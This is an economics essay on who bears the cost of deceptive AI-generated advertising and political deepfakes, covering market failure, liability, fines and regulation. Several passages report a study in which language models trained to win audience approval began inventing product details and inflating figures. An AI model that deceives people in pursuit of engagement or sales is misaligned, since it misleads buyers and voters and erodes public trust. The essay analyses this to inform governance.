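# Who pays for deceptive AI-generated advertising and political messages: externalities, liability and the case for governance

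## How the cost of a deceptive message reaches the public

AI-generated persuasion is AI-made text, audio or images that change what people buy, believe or vote for. Companies use AI systems to write sales pitches, campaigns use them to sharpen their appeals to voters, and influencers use them to win attention for their posts. The world spent more than $700 billion on advertising in 2021, about 0.75 per cent of world output, according to *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023). Much persuasion does no harm, but a false message harms someone, often someone other than the sender.

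*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) states that the public typically bears the costs of deceptive product claims and social media disinformation, while the organisations that deploy the AI systems may have to answer for them only when the law finds them liable. A footnote adds that economists often call this a market failure, citing Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) and Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). The pairing is odd because Coase wrote his article to show that the remedies economists had drawn from Pigou were often the wrong ones. El and Zou offered their claim about who bears the costs as a premise. Their experiment tested whether training AI models to win over an audience makes them deceptive, and it did not measure those costs or who bears them.

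### What counts as deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. It defines deception as the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. A shop that plays on a customer's loneliness to sell a subscription may manipulate the customer without deceiving them.

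American advertising law has a narrower test. Under a policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably (FTC, 1983). "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency need not show that the claim actually fooled anyone. But a baker does not deceive by selling "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few customers think it came from Denmark.

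The agency also generally leaves alone puffery, vague praise ("the best ever") that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. Puffery can be hard to distinguish from a deceptive claim. The FTC once refused to excuse the words "electronic miracle" for a television antenna, because the seller's other exaggerations made them more credible. El and Zou give a more recent example from AI-written pitches for a watch case. One model's original pitch did not mention the material. After one kind of training, its pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", which El and Zou call a grey area. After a different kind of training, it included "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description given to the model did not mention silicone.

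Outside commerce, false content is usually called misinformation, whatever the intent, and disinformation if someone spreads it to deceive. Posting the wrong polling date is misinformation even if it is a mistake, and it is also disinformation if a campaign worker does it to keep opponents at home. AI blurs the distinction because, as Burtell and Woodside point out, an AI system may change people's beliefs without its designers intending it. In El and Zou's experiment, a model turned a reported death toll of at least 78 into 80. They count that as disinformation, though it is hard to say who, if anyone, intended to deceive.

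### From developer to audience

This section traces the costs of two deceptive messages. The first is the silicone claim, assuming that the case is really cheap plastic. The second is a hypothetical deepfake (realistic synthetic footage of a person doing or saying something they never did) in which a candidate for county office appears to promise to close the local hospital. A rival's supporter makes it with a commercial video generator and posts it four days before the vote.

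Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, mostly determines whether anyone along the way pays. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they were careless. A shop that checked its AI-written descriptions against the supplier's data sheet and missed one error might owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay anyway. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability has general advantages over negligence in controlling risk, and he criticises American law for exempting common dangerous activities from strict liability. Advertising is very common, but few courts would call it dangerous in the way gas pipelines are.

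The developer, the firm that builds the model, collects a fee when customers use a model it hosts. It may collect nothing when they download one whose weights it has released, but it loses little in either case. It can turn some business away. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model further on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media engagement. Making the developer pay is difficult. Under strict liability for defective products, the injured need not prove exactly how the manufacturer was careless, as Lumen Learning explains in a course text. But Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that the American rule covers physical harm, and an overpriced watch case or a lost election causes none. It also notes that many courts send people who have lost only money to warranty law, which concerns the promises attached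 to a sale.

The next party is the deployer, who uses the model to send the message. The seller of the watch case keeps the money from the sale and is the easiest party to pursue. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so it would not have to prove that buyers care about silicone, and none of its three conditions depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence. The supporter who posted the video gains votes for a favoured candidate and faces a different body of law. A later FTC enforcement statement (2016) covers only commercial speech, which does not include a campaign video. The rival candidate could sue for defamation, but a judgment would come long after the votes are counted. To recover damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs, a plaintiff must also show that the defendant caused the loss, as the University of Iowa Pressbooks' *Introduction to Tort Law* explains,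 and it is very hard to show that one video moved the last few hundred votes. If the supporter is anonymous, abroad or broke, and so what lawyers call judgment-proof, the rival may win and still collect nothing.

The online marketplace that lists the watch case takes a commission on it, and the social network that carries the video sells advertising around it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has since 1996 largely shielded platforms from suits over what their users post. A marketplace still has its own reason to police false listings, because shoppers who feel cheated go elsewhere. That reason is probably weaker for a social network, whose users may never learn that the video was false and may have enjoyed sharing it.

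The audience bears most of the loss. The seller knows what the product is made of, or could find out, but the buyer cannot easily check from a photograph. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and its size varies with the product. The FTC reasons that sellers have little incentive to lie about inexpensive goods that people buy often and can easily judge, because they want repeat customers. In the fourth edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1932), Pigou described the other extreme, patent medicines sold to poor and ignorant buyers. He noted that sellers had little temptation to cheat railway companies, which had testing departments.

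An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is left out of its price, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes it as what happens when prices do not fully capture costs. The buyer's loss is not an externality, because she is a party to the sale, but the false claim also harms people outside it. A competitor who honestly describes a plastic case may lose business, and shoppers who have been deceived once start to doubt accurate descriptions as well.

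People's general readiness to believe a description, or a recording of a candidate's voice, is a public good. One person can rely on it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Pigou borrowed the example of a lighthouse, whose owner cannot conveniently collect a toll from the ships it guides. Markets supply too little of such goods because the people who maintain them cannot charge everyone who benefits. By the same reasoning, someone who damages public trust does not pay for all of the damage.

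Nearly all the harm from the video is external. The voters who believed it didn't buy anything, so they can't return a product for a refund, and people who never saw it are still governed by whoever wins.

### Charging for the harm, or bargaining over it

Pigou's general remedy was to make whoever causes a harm pay for it. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, equals the harm an act does to others, so whoever decides on the act has to take that harm into account. Pigou thought Britain's petrol duty, which paid for roads that motor cars wore out, partly applied this principle.

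Coase put numbers on Pigou's example of a railway whose engines throw sparks. A second daily train earns $100 and costs $50 to run, so the railway runs it. Its sparks burn $60 worth of crops, which leaves the country $10 worse off. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it cancels the second train.

Pigou did not think a tax was enough to deal with dishonest advertising, however. A tax suits an activity that is worth having in moderation, like driving. In his analysis, deception usually does net damage from the first pound spent on it, because it diverts labour and materials into making things that people buy under a false impression. If a tax on deception still brings in revenue, the deception is continuing. He therefore called for prohibition, and on fraudulent company promotion he added that the laws would work only if public inspectors could enforce them without waiting for the victims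 to act. The contents pages of the 1920 edition already list penal laws as the remedy for fraudulent practices. Pigou's work therefore supports El and Zou's diagnosis, but not the use of a tax alone against deceptive advertising.

Coase thought this approach began in the wrong place. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting B from A harms A, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land, where a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if the extra meat is worth the $3 on top of his other costs. The legal rule determines who pays whom, but it doesn't change the size of the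 herd as long as bargaining costs nothing.

Coase also noticed that compensation changes how victims behave. A farmer who is fully paid for crops burnt by passing trains has no reason to plant away from the railway line. In Coase's example, the extra planting doubles the fire damage and the railway shuts down, although the country would have been $20 better off if the trains had kept running and the railway had paid no compensation. Similarly, a buyer who is certain of a refund might stop checking product descriptions.

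The argument from reciprocity fits deception less well than it fits cattle, because people want meat and trains, while the false word "silicone" benefits only the seller. But checking messages takes staff and time, and a rule broad enough to stop most false messages will also stop or delay some true ones. In a 1974 article, Coase argued that governments should approach the market for ideas in the same way as the market for goods.

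Coase's bargain breaks down when there are many victims. Suppose a false claim costs each of a million buyers five cents, $50,000 in all, and earns the seller $30,000. If bargaining were free, the buyers could pay the seller $40,000 to withdraw the claim, and both sides would be better off. If the law instead gave buyers a right to the truth, the seller would have to offer them at least $50,000 for permission to lie, which is more than the lie earns. But Coase noted that an actual bargain requires finding the other parties, telling them that one wants to deal, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that everyone keeps to it. Reading an email about the scheme would take more than five cents' worth of a buyer's time. Each buyer would also do best to let the others pay, since the seller withdraws the claim for everybody or for nobody. Deception is also harder to bargain over than smoke,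 because a buyer who knows enough to start bargaining is no longer deceived.

Small losses discourage lawsuits for much the same reason. Pigou cited a 1918 investigation which found that smoke cost a working-class household in Manchester an extra seven and a half old pence a week in fuel and washing materials. Hardly anyone would sue over that, but the total for the city was more than £290,000 a year. Coase accepted that government regulation is most likely to improve matters when many people are involved. He also warned that officials make mistakes and respond to political pressure, and that it is sometimes best to do nothing.

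People who write about deceptive AI-generated messages take four positions. Some say the market fails because senders keep the gains from deception while buyers, voters and honest rivals bear most of the losses. Advocates of liability want courts and regulators to make senders, and sometimes developers, pay for the harm afterward. Others think that payment comes too late or never, and want rules that apply in advance, such as a duty to disclose that AI made the message. Opponents say new rules would do more harm than good because they would burden honest speech and the worst offenders would ignore them.

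## The case that the market fails

The economic case has two parts, which differ in why people believe a false message and in who bears the harm. A shopper who wrongly thinks a watch case is silicone would like to know the truth but can't easily find it out, and she wastes her own money. A voter who is fooled by the hospital video could perhaps find out the truth but gains almost nothing by trying, and most of the harm from the mistake falls on other people.

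### Buyers who cannot tell

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out the shopper's problem using second-hand cars. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad one), but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs as well.

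In one of Akerlof's examples, this goes on until there is no market left. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. The same happens at every other price, because the average car on offer is never worth more than three-quarters of its price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

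Cheated buyers lose money, but Akerlof thought the larger cost of dishonesty was the honest trade that never takes place. Buyers also spend time protecting themselves. He described Indian housewives who picked through rice from the local bazaar to remove stones of the same colour and shape that someone had added on purpose.

False listings can drive honest sellers of watch cases out of the market. Suppose, for illustration, that a silicone case costs $12 to make and is worth $20 to buyers, while a plastic one costs $4 and is worth $6. Every seller lists their cases as silicone, and buyers know only what share of the listings are true. If half are true, a case is worth $13 on average and sells for up to that. At $13, an honest seller makes $1 on each case and a dishonest one makes $9. Once fewer than about 43 per cent of the listings are true, buyers will no longer pay the $12 that an honest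 seller needs. The honest sellers leave, buyers realise that every case listed as silicone is plastic, and the price drops to $6. Buyers would have valued each silicone case that is no longer made at $8 more than it cost to make.

Buyers in this example lose nothing on average while honest sellers are still trading, because they know how likely a listing is to be false and pay less accordingly. Honest sellers bear the loss, first through lower prices and then by going out of business. Each new false listing makes every true one a little less believable. If buyers underestimate how many listings are false, they overpay and lose money too.

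This can happen without AI. AI matters if it makes false descriptions cheaper to write or harder to spot, and so brings a market closer to the point at which honest sellers give up. A few more false claims may do little damage in a market where most claims are true, but they could end honest trade in one where honest sellers are already close to giving up.

Akerlof thought that several arrangements can keep such markets from collapsing. Guarantees shift the risk from the buyer to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. Licences show that a doctor or a barber has reached a certain standard. He warned that these arrangements can also concentrate power. An online marketplace that vouches for its sellers is probably a modern example.

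Such remedies work best when the seller expects to stay in business. A guarantee from a shop that opened last week under an invented name is worth very little, and an AI system can write the guarantee as easily as the product description. But well-known companies sometimes mislead buyers too. Rhodes and Wilson (2018), in *False advertising*, point to widespread evidence that firms overstate the value of their products. Their examples include Dannon, which paid $21 million to 39 American states after misleading people about the health benefits of a yogurt, and Skechers, which paid $40 million after falsely stating that its toning shoes helped with weight loss.

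### Voters with no reason to check

Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why a sensible voter may choose to know very little about politics, which economists call rational ignorance. Suppose a voter sees the fake video in which a candidate promises to close the county hospital. If keeping the hospital is worth $2,000 to her, and changing her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result, then finding out whether the video is genuine is worth at most 20 cents to her. But if the county has 30,000 residents who each value the hospital as much as she does, choosing the wrong candidate could cost them $60 million in all.

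A shopper who checks the silicone claim gets the whole benefit of checking, but when a voter checks the video, the benefit is shared with everyone in the county. Better tools for checking would therefore probably help shoppers more than voters. Even a free and perfect deepfake detector would take a minute to use, and few people would give up a minute for 20 cents.

Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes don't cancel out, because many voters make the same ones. If uninformed voters guessed at random instead, their mistakes would roughly cancel out, and better-informed voters would decide the result. Caplan also argued that people keep false political beliefs they enjoy because being wrong does them almost no harm, which he called rational irrationality. A deceptive video likewise pushes voters toward the same mistake, and it may work best on people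 who want it to be true.

The best reply to this argument is that voters don't have to check the video themselves, because the candidate in it and her party have every reason to expose it. But voters then have to decide which side to believe when both have a stake in the result, and four days is not long to persuade them. They could rely on a journalist who has no such stake, but someone would have to pay for the reporting.

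### Who pays for the truth

Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof and Michael Spence for work on markets in which some people know more than others. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025), he and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia University, treat information as a public good. People who read an expensive investigation tell their friends, who learn the findings without paying, so newspapers investigate too little. Correcting falsehoods has the same problem, because a fact-checker who exposes the hospital video helps the whole county but can't charge anyone for it.

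For a long time advertising kept this problem under control. Good reporting attracted readers, who attracted advertisers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call the arrangement "peculiar, but workable". Search engines and social media then took many of the readers, partly by showing them what newspapers had found out. AI systems can go further by combining several articles into one answer that leaves readers little reason to visit any of them.

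Sanford Grossman and Stiglitz made a related argument about financial markets in 1980. They showed that if market prices already reflected everything anyone knew, nobody would pay to find anything out, and prices would soon have no information to reflect. A machine that passed on all news instantly and for free could similarly weaken the incentive to gather it.

Makers of false content don't have this problem, because they have no research to pay for. Stiglitz gave the example of vaccines in an interview with Gioino (2026), *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade*. Researchers test a vaccine and publish one article reporting that it works, while opponents of vaccination are far more active online and produce many more.

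Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that before social media, most economic theories of information assumed that people told the truth, though not necessarily the whole truth. *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation*, a survey by Stiglitz and Kosenko, reports that later research has shown governments can improve matters through fraud laws and disclosure requirements when disinformation is present.

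### A model of truth and lies

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet turned their argument into a mathematical model. In it, newspapers, websites and other producers that earn money from visits each decide how much true and how much false content to publish. Some producers lie for political reasons, and the model can include them by giving the political benefit a money value.

A share ω (omega) of readers can always tell truth from lies without effort, and the rest cannot tell at all. The informed readers spend their time only on true content, while the uninformed spread theirs over everything. Both groups read more when there is more content, but their reading time grows more slowly than the amount of content. A number between 0 and 1, σ (sigma), sets how much more slowly. If σ is 0.5, four times as much content attracts only twice as much reading time.

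Lies are cheaper to produce than the truth. The relative cost of a lie is θ, so θ = 0.3 means a false article costs 30 cents for every dollar a true one costs.

True articles earn money from both informed and uninformed readers, while false ones earn money only from the uninformed. Producers favour whichever kind earns more per dollar spent. As they publish more false articles, true ones become scarce, and informed readers spend more time on each true article, which makes true articles more profitable again. The market settles where the extra money a true article earns from informed readers equals its extra cost.

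If both groups of readers value information equally, lies then make up this share of new content:

P = 1 − [(ω/(1−ω)) · (θ/(1−θ))]^(1/(1−σ))

The formula holds as long as the expression in square brackets is at most 1. If it is greater than 1, producers publish only the truth. This condition simplifies to a rule that lies appear only when ω and θ add up to less than 1. For example, if 60 per cent of readers can spot lies, producers lie only if a lie costs less than 40 per cent as much as the truth.

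Suppose ω is 0.6 and σ is 0.5. With θ at 0.4, the bracket equals 1 and P is 0. With θ at 0.3, the bracket is about 0.64 and its square is about 0.41, so lies make up about 59 per cent of new content. With θ at 0.2, they make up about 86 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, so the results are not estimates. The table below shows how much the results also depend on σ.

| Relative cost of a lie (θ), with ω = 0.6 | Share of lies if σ = 0.2 | Share of lies if σ = 0.5 | Share of lies if σ = 0.8 |
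|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 59% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 86% | 99% |

P measures what producers publish, not what people read. In the middle column, lies make up 59 per cent of new content but only about 30 per cent of all reading time, because informed readers skip them.

The model also shows why people would put too little effort into spotting lies. With θ held at 0.3 and σ at 0.5, raising the informed share from 60 to 65 per cent cuts the share of lies from 59 to 37 per cent. People who remain uninformed meet far fewer lies without doing anything themselves. The model assumes that informed readers gain their skill without effort. If it took effort, they could not charge the others for the benefit.

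AI enters the model in several ways. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are most confident that it lowers θ by making lies very cheap to produce. They also presume that it lowers ω by making lies harder to detect. AI also takes visits away from producers, which in the simplest version of the model leaves the share of lies unchanged but reduces the total amount published, including true content. Finally, AI spreads information faster, which could help or hurt. Each person can draw on more of what others have found, and news becomes cheaper to produce, but being first with a story is worth less.

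In the worst case, these effects lead to what Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse, in which no true information remains. They stress that AI could cause this just by summarising well enough that people stop visiting the original sources, without being superintelligent. They think AI's mistakes are slowing this for now, because people who can't fully trust an answer still check its sources.

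The model fits an influencer or a clickbait site better than the seller of the watch case. Influencers can earn money from attention whether or not their followers buy anything, but the seller has to make a sale, so Akerlof's argument still applies better to ordinary advertising.

### How far to trust the model

The model's biggest omission is reputation. In the model, a producer's future profits don't depend on what it publishes today, so a newspaper loses no future profit by inventing a story. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge in a footnote that adding reputation might be important. They cite a 2025 field experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues, in which greater concern about AI-generated misinformation reduced trust in news overall but increased demand for the most trusted sources. A good reputation therefore becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads. This works like a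 higher θ for producers that have a reputation to lose, but not for anonymous accounts, which have none.

The effect on detection is also an assumption. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet defend it on the grounds that AI is clearly helping people make false content, while users rarely use AI to check everything they read. But they call this an open question, and the answer matters a great deal. If θ fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while better tools raised ω from 0.6 to 0.7, producers would still publish no lies.

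Even the fall in θ is uncertain. AI also makes true reporting cheaper, for example by translating and summarising documents, so θ falls only if the cost of lying falls faster. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, state that it does, because rigorous work still requires original investigation and somebody to take responsibility for it. This is plausible for reporting that depends on finding witnesses and persuading them to talk. But Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet give no figures, and they concede that people's advantage over AI in investigative work may narrow.

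Wei Li, an economist at the University of British Columbia, suggested replacing the sharp division between truth and lies with a scale of quality, on which readers catch some falsehoods and miss others (Li, 2025, *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*). Li also wanted the share of informed readers to depend on how easy it is to check claims. AI might make checking easier, though its errors could make the checks less reliable. Li added that senders can use AI to target the people most likely to believe a message, including some who would normally count as informed.

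Letting readers decide whether to check would probably make the results for shoppers less alarming, because shoppers gain more from checking when there are more lies, and the extra checking would limit the lying. It would help less in elections, where a voter's gain from checking stays close to 20 cents however many lies there are.

Li's most practical complaint was that without even rough estimates of the model's inputs, readers can't tell how large the effects might be or which of them matter most. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet themselves call for research to measure θ, ω and the share of advertising revenue that intermediaries capture. Until someone measures these, the model shows how a market could fill up with lies but not whether today's market is doing so.

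*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents a more elaborate model that includes some of what Li asked for. In the model, readers see an imperfect sign of an article's quality and decide whether to pay to check it. A single platform decides how strictly to moderate and which content to promote. The paper finds three market failures. First, people who make low-quality content ignore the harm it does to readers and to public trust. Second, the platform may promote such content too much and moderate it too little, because it earns money from attention. Third, readers check too little because nobody pays them for the benefit their checking brings to others.

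Researchers have concluded that cheaper AI increases low-quality content, which they call "pollution", and makes society worse off. In a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, pollution took up 57 per cent of the attention market when AI was most expensive and 95 per cent when it was cheapest. The link between AI's cost and overall welfare was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.17.

Zhang and Zhang's simulation is weaker support for Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet than it may seem, because both pairs assume from the start that AI favours bad content. Zhang and Zhang assume that AI can replace people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making good content. Cheaper AI must then cut the cost of bad content more than the cost of good content. The simulation can show that this conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption is true, and the assumption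 becomes less safe as AI systems do more skilled research on their own.

Their results also give little reason to expect an easy fix. They simulated five policies, which raised welfare by between 0.8 and 2.3 per cent. Trust fell under three of them, including the combination of policies that raised welfare the most. That combination barely reduced pollution.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet have since developed their argument in an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) and in a July 2026 article. In the article, they describe AI and human reporting as two systems that could decline together. AI systems build their answers from the work of journalists and researchers. If lost visits and cheaply produced falsehoods damage that work, AI systems have worse material to draw on.

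A follow-up paper, *Information in the Age of AI*, describes three possible outcomes: a market with only truth, a mixed market, and a collapse. In an interview with both economists, Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz placed society in the mixed state, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet worried that it was heading towards a state with only lies. Stiglitz added that people's ability to create deepfakes was ahead of their ability to detect them. Both economists are well placed to judge, but their views rest on their reading of events, because the model can't show which state society is in until someone has measured its inputs.

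### Could some false advertising help buyers?

Rhodes and Wilson found conditions under which a regulator who cares only about buyers should tolerate some false advertising. This contradicts the impression so far that false claims are a pure loss to everyone except the liar.

In one model, a monopolist knows whether its product is good or bad, but buyers do not. A regulator sets a fine for false claims. If the fine is large, a monopolist with a bad product tells the truth. If the fine is small, it always lies, and buyers ignore the claim. If the fine is in between, it lies some of the time, and buyers partly believe the claim.

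Sellers' lies affect buyers in two ways. The persuasion effect leads some buyers to pay too much for a bad product. The price effect helps buyers, because they know that some claims are false and won't pay as much for any product that its seller calls good. Even a monopolist with a good product then has to charge less.

Their numerical example is easier to follow if each unit is counted as $20. The seller is equally likely to have a good watch case or a bad one. A good case is worth $30 more than a bad one to everyone, and each buyer also values the design at between $0 and $20. If the seller never lies, a good case sells for $30 and a bad one for $10.

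Now suppose a seller with a bad case lies half the time. Two out of three cases the seller calls good are good, so buyers count on $20 of extra quality, and the price falls to $20. People who buy a good case save $10. People who buy a falsely described one lose $10 on average, because they pay $20 for something worth $10 to them. Good cases are twice as common as falsely described ones, so the savings outweigh the losses, and buyers as a group do 30 per cent better than if the seller never lied.

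The regulator has to set an expected fine of $15 per potential buyer to get this result. A fine of $25 would stop the lying completely. With a fine below about $10, a seller with a bad case would always lie, and buyers would do somewhat worse than with the $15 fine, though still better than under complete honesty. The seller of a good case does worst, because a good case now brings in $20 instead of $30. Honest sellers lose in Akerlof's account too, but in this example buyers receive much of what those sellers lose.

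How far this applies to AI-written claims depends first on the seller's power over prices. If dozens of shops sell nearly identical watch cases, competition already keeps prices close to costs, and buyers' doubts can't push them much lower. But competition doesn't always remove the effect. Rhodes and Wilson cite work by Salvatore Piccolo and colleagues (2015) on two rival firms with products of different quality. When both were allowed to claim high quality, they looked alike and had to compete harder on price. Strict fines on false claims can also hurt honest firms. In *Regulating Product Communication*, a model of competing sellers, such fines can leave firms worse off whether their products are good or bad.

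Buyers also need a fairly accurate idea of how often claims are false, and AI could quickly make their estimates wrong. If the share of false descriptions doubles in a year and shoppers don't notice, they keep paying the old price, and the persuasion effect grows without the price effect that is supposed to offset it. A pitch that an AI system writes for one customer is even harder to discount, because she can't compare it with what other customers saw.

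Rhodes and Wilson find that a regulator should eliminate false claims in many cases, such as when the low-quality product is unsafe or especially damaging. An AI-written advertisement for a useless cancer treatment would clearly be one of them. In their milder example, the maker of Nurofen sold four painkillers for specific kinds of pain at twice the price of its normal product, although they were effectively identical. The company paid a fine of 6 million Australian dollars for a strategy that had earned an estimated 45 million. Nobody suffered physical harm, and Rhodes and Wilson suggest that this moderate fine may have been about right. An AI-written exaggeration about a harmless product from a dominant brand would be most similar to this case.

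Lying can also discourage companies from making better products, because customers won't pay full value for quality they can't be sure of. When Rhodes and Wilson added this effect to their model, the best fine stayed the same or rose, although some lying could still be best for buyers.

AI may change the fine that sellers expect, even if the law stays the same. The expected cost of a false claim to a seller is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, plus the cost of producing the claim. If a seller can use AI to write and post thousands of versions of a claim for almost nothing, a regulator will probably check a smaller share of them. The level of enforcement that used to allow about the right amount of false advertising could then allow too much.

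The model has only one seller, so it also leaves out the damage that one company's lies do to everyone else's credibility. It doesn't apply to the hospital video either, because buyers in the model benefit only through lower prices. Voters who learn to distrust every recording get no lower price to compensate them, and honest candidates find it harder to prove anything to them.

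## The case for making senders and developers pay afterwards

Supporters of liability mostly agree that the market fails. They would let companies and campaigns send what they like, and make them pay afterwards if a false message does harm. The Republican senator Josh Hawley pointed out in a press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

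### The argument for liability

A regulator who writes rules in advance has to know what can go wrong, how a company could prevent it and what prevention would cost. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a court applying strict liability needs to know only how much harm the company did.

A company that has to pay for all the harm its false claims cause can decide for itself how much checking to do, because checking saves it money only when the harm prevented exceeds the cost. Suppose a shop can pay someone $2 to check each AI-written description, which cuts the chance of a false claim from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Checking is worthwhile if a false claim would cost buyers $100, since it prevents $4 of harm on average, but not if a false claim would cost them $40, since it then prevents only $1.60.

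A negligence rule can lead to as much checking as strict liability, but a court has to decide how much checking was reasonable, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. Negligence also does little to limit how many messages a sender posts. Suppose a shop uses AI to post a million product descriptions and checks them carefully enough that only one in a thousand is false. It posts about a thousand false descriptions and owes nothing, because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability it pays for each false one, so it has a reason to consider posting fewer.

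Under liability, honest senders also need no licence or label before speaking, at least in principle. In its summary of the bill that Hawley co-sponsored, the Senate Judiciary Committee stresses that the bill prescribes no particular steps for developers and works by "holding companies accountable for their choices".

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of harm on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. For the false silicone claim, that is usually the seller, who can read the supplier's data sheet in a minute. But if the same model generates false claims about materials for many shops, the developer may be able to prevent the errors at a lower cost. A $5 check by each of 500,000 shops costs $2.5 million, so a $1 million change to the model that made those checks unnecessary would save $1.5 million. Shavell notes that Calabresi's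 approach assumes one party can prevent the harm alone. The developer may only be able to make errors rarer, in which case the seller still has to catch the rest.

Liability could also repair the watch-case market in which false listings drove out honest sellers. When buyers trust listings, a case described as silicone can sell for up to $20. A seller who passes off a plastic case that cost $4 as silicone then makes $16, compared with $2 for selling it honestly at $6. An expected payment of $14 would remove the gain from lying, and it equals the buyer's loss from paying $20 for a case worth $6.

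### How large the payment has to be

If p is the chance that the sender has to pay and D is the amount, the expected payment is p × D. For the sender to take the whole harm, H, into account, the expected payment must be at least as large as the harm:

p × D ≥ H, so D ≥ H/p

If only one wrongdoer in ten pays, that one should pay ten times the harm. Jeremy Bentham had an early version of this idea, and Gary Becker made it part of modern economics in his 1968 article on crime and punishment.

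Suppose a company sends a false claim to a million people. Of these, 20,000 buy the product and overpay by $30 each, a total harm of $600,000. The company earns $400,000 from the lie and faces a 5 per cent chance of having to pay for the harm.

| Payment if the company loses in court | Expected payment | Expected profit from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Damages equal to the harm: $600,000 | $30,000 | $370,000 |
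| All the assets of a company worth $1 million | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| The harm plus nine times as much in punitive damages: $6 million | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| The harm divided by p: $12 million | $600,000 | −$200,000 |

If damages only equal the harm, the lie is very profitable. It stops being profitable when damages reach $8 million, and the company takes the whole harm into account when they reach $12 million. But a company with $1 million in assets faces an expected loss of at most $50,000, whatever the court awards. To deter that company through damages alone, the chance of paying would have to rise from 5 per cent to at least 40 per cent.

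The table includes punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) of nine times the harm because American courts seldom go further. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional. The lie in this example is still profitable after a ninefold award.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Under Polinsky and Shavell's principle, a national brand that made a false claim in a television advertisement, where rivals and regulators could easily spot it, would pay damages roughly equal to the harm, while a seller who used AI to send each customer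 a different private message would pay many times the harm. If private messages cut the chance of having to pay from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the right award in the example would rise to $60 million.

Polinsky and Shavell also mention a reason for punitive damages that doesn't depend on wrongdoers escaping liability. Punitive damages can take away what someone gains from a malicious act, since society has no reason to value that gain. The profit from a deliberate lie is arguably such a gain. But they warn that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible.

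When damages are a large multiple of the harm, wrong verdicts become expensive too. An honest seller with a one in 200 chance of wrongly losing a $12 million case faces an expected cost of $60,000, twice what the liar faces when damages equal the harm. The honest seller might then drop true claims that would be hard to prove in court.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works well when private parties know more about the risk than the government does, and it usually costs less to run. Regulation works well when the people who cause harm could not pay for it or would escape being sued.

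In marketing, sellers' knowledge of their products is a reason to prefer liability, because an agency would have to inspect millions of listings to learn the same facts. The main thing sellers may not know is how the model behaves. A developer that has tested its model may know how often it invents a product's materials, but a shop that rents the model probably doesn't.

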